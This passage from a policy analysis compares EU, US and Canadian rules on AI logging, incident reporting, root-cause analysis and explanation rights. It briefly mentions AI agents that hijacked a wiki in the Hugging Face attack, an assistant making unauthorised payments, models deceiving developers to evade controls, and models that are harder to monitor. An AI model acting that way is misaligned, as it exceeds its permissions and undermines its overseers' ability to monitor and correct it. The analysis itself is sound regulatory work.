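None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

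The advisory assistant might never be covered, because Annex III includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice. A firm could therefore run an assistant that moves clients' money and have no duty under Article 12 to log its actions.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The 2026 amendment gives the delay in the standards as one reason for postponing the rules. Until the standards are final, auditors have no agreed list of log fields to check against.

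### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property, so a client's loss in the advisory example might or might not count.

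The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, and less time if the incident involves a death or critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

That causal link is between the system and the harm. A payment ledger and a trace could establish that the assistant made the unauthorised transaction, and the firm could then report it without knowing why the model acted. The provider must then investigate "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action, which is harder. Article 73 does not specify how to find the cause.

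To protect the evidence, the provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The rule requires only a warning, which might still arrive too late for the authorities to copy anything. Replaying the incident on a separate copy would not normally break the rule, but retraining the live model to see whether the fault disappears could. The provisions on corrective action can conflict with this rule, since a provider should not leave a dangerous system running just to preserve evidence. It is sensible to save the weights, settings and retrieval store before making the fix.

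Article 73 might not have prevented the model update that hampered the regulator in the advisory example, because its ban applies to the provider of the high-risk system, and a different company may supply the underlying model.

It is unclear whether anyone has to file an Article 73 report yet. The 2026 amendment postponed only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is not in any of them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement does not extend to other duties for high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Article 73 as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

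However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The exemption for existing systems also covers almost the whole Act, not just the logging rules. Read literally, it would exempt any high-risk system on the market today from Article 73 until someone significantly changes its design after the later date. A cautious provider would report a serious incident anyway.

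The official guidance doesn't settle much either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. The Commission's accompanying form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the provider realised it was reportable. Those dates would help an auditor see whether the provider delayed. In August 2026 the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft. Separate guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due in September 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

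Latham & Watkins (2025) put the possible fines at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, and advised companies to preserve evidence.

### Root causes and general-purpose models

The companies that make the most capable models must already report serious incidents. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes from the amount of computing used to train them. It requires their providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

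A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Its deadlines for a first report resemble those of Article 73, with an extra category for cybersecurity. All the deadlines run from the day the company learns of the incident.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
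| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code then requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule gives companies a realistic amount of time to establish causes. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026 and published its technical report 37 days later. A five-day report could have described the attack but not provided a tested explanation.

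The report must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This requirement is closer to what a forensic investigation covers than anything in Article 73. But when the Code was in draft, Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not described how to carry out a root-cause analysis or what information to base it on. The final Code lists what the analysis should cover but still doesn't prescribe a test, so a provider could submit either an attribution score or the results of 400 replays in its root-cause analysis.

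The duty also has a gap for models that a company has not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, but an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) nevertheless conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose the attack to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The case for reporting would presumably have been weaker if GPT-5.6 Sol had not taken part.

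OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and outside researchers discovered the takeover before OpenAI or the AI Office did. A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident is no use until the company notices it.

In August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission further asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Answering the first two questions requires records, but an answer to the third is useful only if the company knows what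 caused the incidents.

### What people can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person significantly affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation. This right covers decisions that the deployer based on output from most kinds of system listed in Annex III. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet this requirement by explaining that software produced a risk score, an employee reviewed it, and the bank refused the loan because of the applicant's high existing debts. It would not have to show what happened inside the model.

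The duty falls on the deployer. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the provider must supply the information the deployer needs, through the instructions required by Article 13. Article 13 was postponed in 2026, but Article 86 was not. Whether people can already use the right under Article 86 is as uncertain as it is for Article 73, but even if they can, deployers cannot yet insist on those instructions.

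The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a stronger right, which the EU Court of Justice ruled on in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor credit risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and a complex formula or a description of every computational step is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

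That is a counterfactual explanation. The word "actually" also rules out a plausible account of a procedure that wasn't used. For a language model, an accurate explanation would often have to give a rate. For example, a firm might have to tell a customer that when it replayed her application many times, the assistant refused it 80 per cent of the time with her recorded income and 20 per cent of the time with a higher one.

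The ruling covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A client whose money the assistant moved without permission might be able to rely on it, but a client who followed the assistant's bad advice would find that harder, because the client made the decision.

### Incident reports and audits in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but the statute does not require a root-cause analysis.

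It also covers few incidents. Most of the categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour and requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. The fraud in the advisory example would not come close to qualifying, and it is at best arguable that the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) cite that attack as evidence that the US needs better rules on sharing information.

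New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer may have only those three days to investigate after discovering an incident, so its first report will mostly contain what its logs already show.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on outside checking. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An annual audit can check whether a company keeps the records it promised to keep, but it may come too late to preserve the context behind a particular incident.

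At the federal level, the audits are voluntary for now. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Federal investigators can also use older laws. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents, reportedly including ones about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. In such an inquiry, investigators can compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote at the time. They can show that the company misdescribed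 its safeguards without establishing why a model acted as it did.

### Banks and insurers

The advisory firm would probably deal with its financial supervisor first. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. The first notice is due no later than 24 hours after discovery, and the final report follows once the firm completes a root-cause analysis. A&O Shearman explains that under the Commission's draft guidance, financial firms that already report under DORA would report separately under Article 73 only when an incident breaches fundamental rights.

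DORA was written for failures and attacks on computer systems. A prompt injection that triggers a payment fits its definition of an incident quite well. If a properly working model steers clients towards a bad product, the firm could argue that nothing compromised its systems, and might therefore not report it under DORA.

US banks have less specific guidance than they did a year ago on AI assistants that write advice and make payments. From 2011, the Federal Reserve told banks in its letter SR 11-7 to document their models well enough for an outsider to understand how they worked and what their limits were, and to have competent people challenge the models independently. In April 2026 regulators replaced the letter with guidance that still covers conventional credit-scoring models but excludes generative and agentic AI, including these assistants. Banks remain responsible for the harm the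 assistants do, but they have to work out what to document from more general rules.

From May 2027, guideline E-23 from Canada's financial supervisor will cover AI models, including those bought from outside suppliers. Institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models, document them in proportion to their risk, and continue to monitor them. In July 2026, Friesen noted in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare. The requirements mainly concern record-keeping, but the records would make it easier to investigate the cause of an incident later.

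Some supervisors doubt that banks can meet stricter demands for explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, describes serious limitations in current explanation techniques, including inaccurate and unstable results. It suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided the bank manages the risks in other ways. That may be reasonable when approving a credit model, but good average performance doesn't show what went wrong in an incident.

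### Do regulators leave the method open?

People in the field sometimes claim that regulators mostly want records and let the company decide how to analyze causes. The table groups the main rules by what they require.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Main demand | Requirement about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Record | None |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Applicable on paper, effect disputed | Record, then causal account | Link between system and harm, then an investigation |
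| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | In force, Code voluntary | Record and causal account | Root-cause analysis |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicable on paper, effect uncertain | Explanation to a person | Main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | In force | Explanation to a person | Principles actually applied |
| DORA | In force | Record and causal account | Root-cause analysis |
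| California SB 53 | In force | Record | None |
| Canada's E-23 | From May 2027 | Record | None specific to incidents |

None of these rules requires a company to replay an incident, or specifies how many runs to make or how to report the uncertainty. The EU Court of Justice came closest by suggesting a counterfactual, but it was describing what a company should tell a customer.

The Code of Practice and DORA both require companies to report an incident's root cause, so a company that sent only logs would not comply with either. California's law and the AI Act's logging rules do not require one.

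Regulators have good reason to leave the method open, because techniques for examining models change quickly. A rule written in 2020 might have required SHAP scores, which later research showed to be a poor guide to how changing an input would affect a model's output. But without a standard for rejecting a weak analysis, a regulator may accept it. A rule could avoid both problems by requiring companies to disclose which tests support each causal claim, with the number of runs and the results, without naming a technique.

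### When the duty and the evidence are in different hands

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that EU law is getting better at identifying who must explain a decision, but that the responsible organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents or settings that produced a particular result. Several suppliers may each hold part of the record.

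The reporting rules can require a deployer to investigate a system whose weights and training data it has never seen. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that if the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, including the duty to investigate. They add that providers still have no standard way to disclose evidence to an investigator.

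Contracts can close some of the gap. Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty finable, although the duty is postponed with the rest of that section. DORA already requires contracts for technology services to include help after an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. The firm in the advisory example should use that clause to require replays on the original model version, because a general promise of "assistance" might bring only a summary.

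Regulators are also gaining the power to get evidence directly. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can order companies to give access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep any data it considers necessary. It can also appoint outside experts and fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office alone supervises some systems and receives the serious-incident reports about them. These are mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so the powers are strongest where one company holds most of the evidence. For general-purpose models, the Commission can separately request documents and evaluate the model.

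A retention order can't bring back conversations that the model provider has already deleted.

### Arguments over stricter rules

Privacy is the strongest objection to longer and fuller logs. The assistant's context may contain a client's income, debts and family circumstances, and storing these records creates a target for attackers. Ezell and colleagues accept that retention policies must balance the value of logs against privacy and storage costs, so they would keep logs longer only for riskier uses and for incidents under investigation. That seems better than a single retention period for every system, because a payment agent and a tool that sorts job applications create different risks.

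Companies also object that an investigation could expose trade secrets. Under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in C-203/22, a company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court rather than refuse outright. The authority or court then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. Regulators could treat weights and training data similarly, and Ezell and colleagues propose secure access for investigators, including on a developer's premises. The regulator would then need staff able to use that access.

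Some requirements are more burdensome than others. According to the 2026 amendment, delayed standards and slow national preparations had made the AI Act more burdensome than expected. But tamper-evident logging takes very few resources, as the tests of Agent Flight Recorder showed. Investigating a cause can also take few resources if editing a prompt and replaying it is enough, but it can take a great many, as the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack did. Regulators could therefore justify requiring firms to keep enough evidence for a full causal investigation, but would find it hard to justify requiring one for every incident.

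Fear of liability may discourage companies from reporting. The Commission has tried to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That helps with the first notice but is less reassuring for a root-cause analysis, which a client's lawyer would want to read.

The argument for stricter rules rests largely on incentives. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings and may not use the best available methods of causal analysis. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the most demanding duties on AI companies depend on the companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations. The Commission has started to do this. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was adding 38 people to the AI Office and could interview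 companies' staff during investigations. Those 38 people will have to monitor companies in Europe, the US and China, so in most incidents the regulator will still rely on the company's own explanation.
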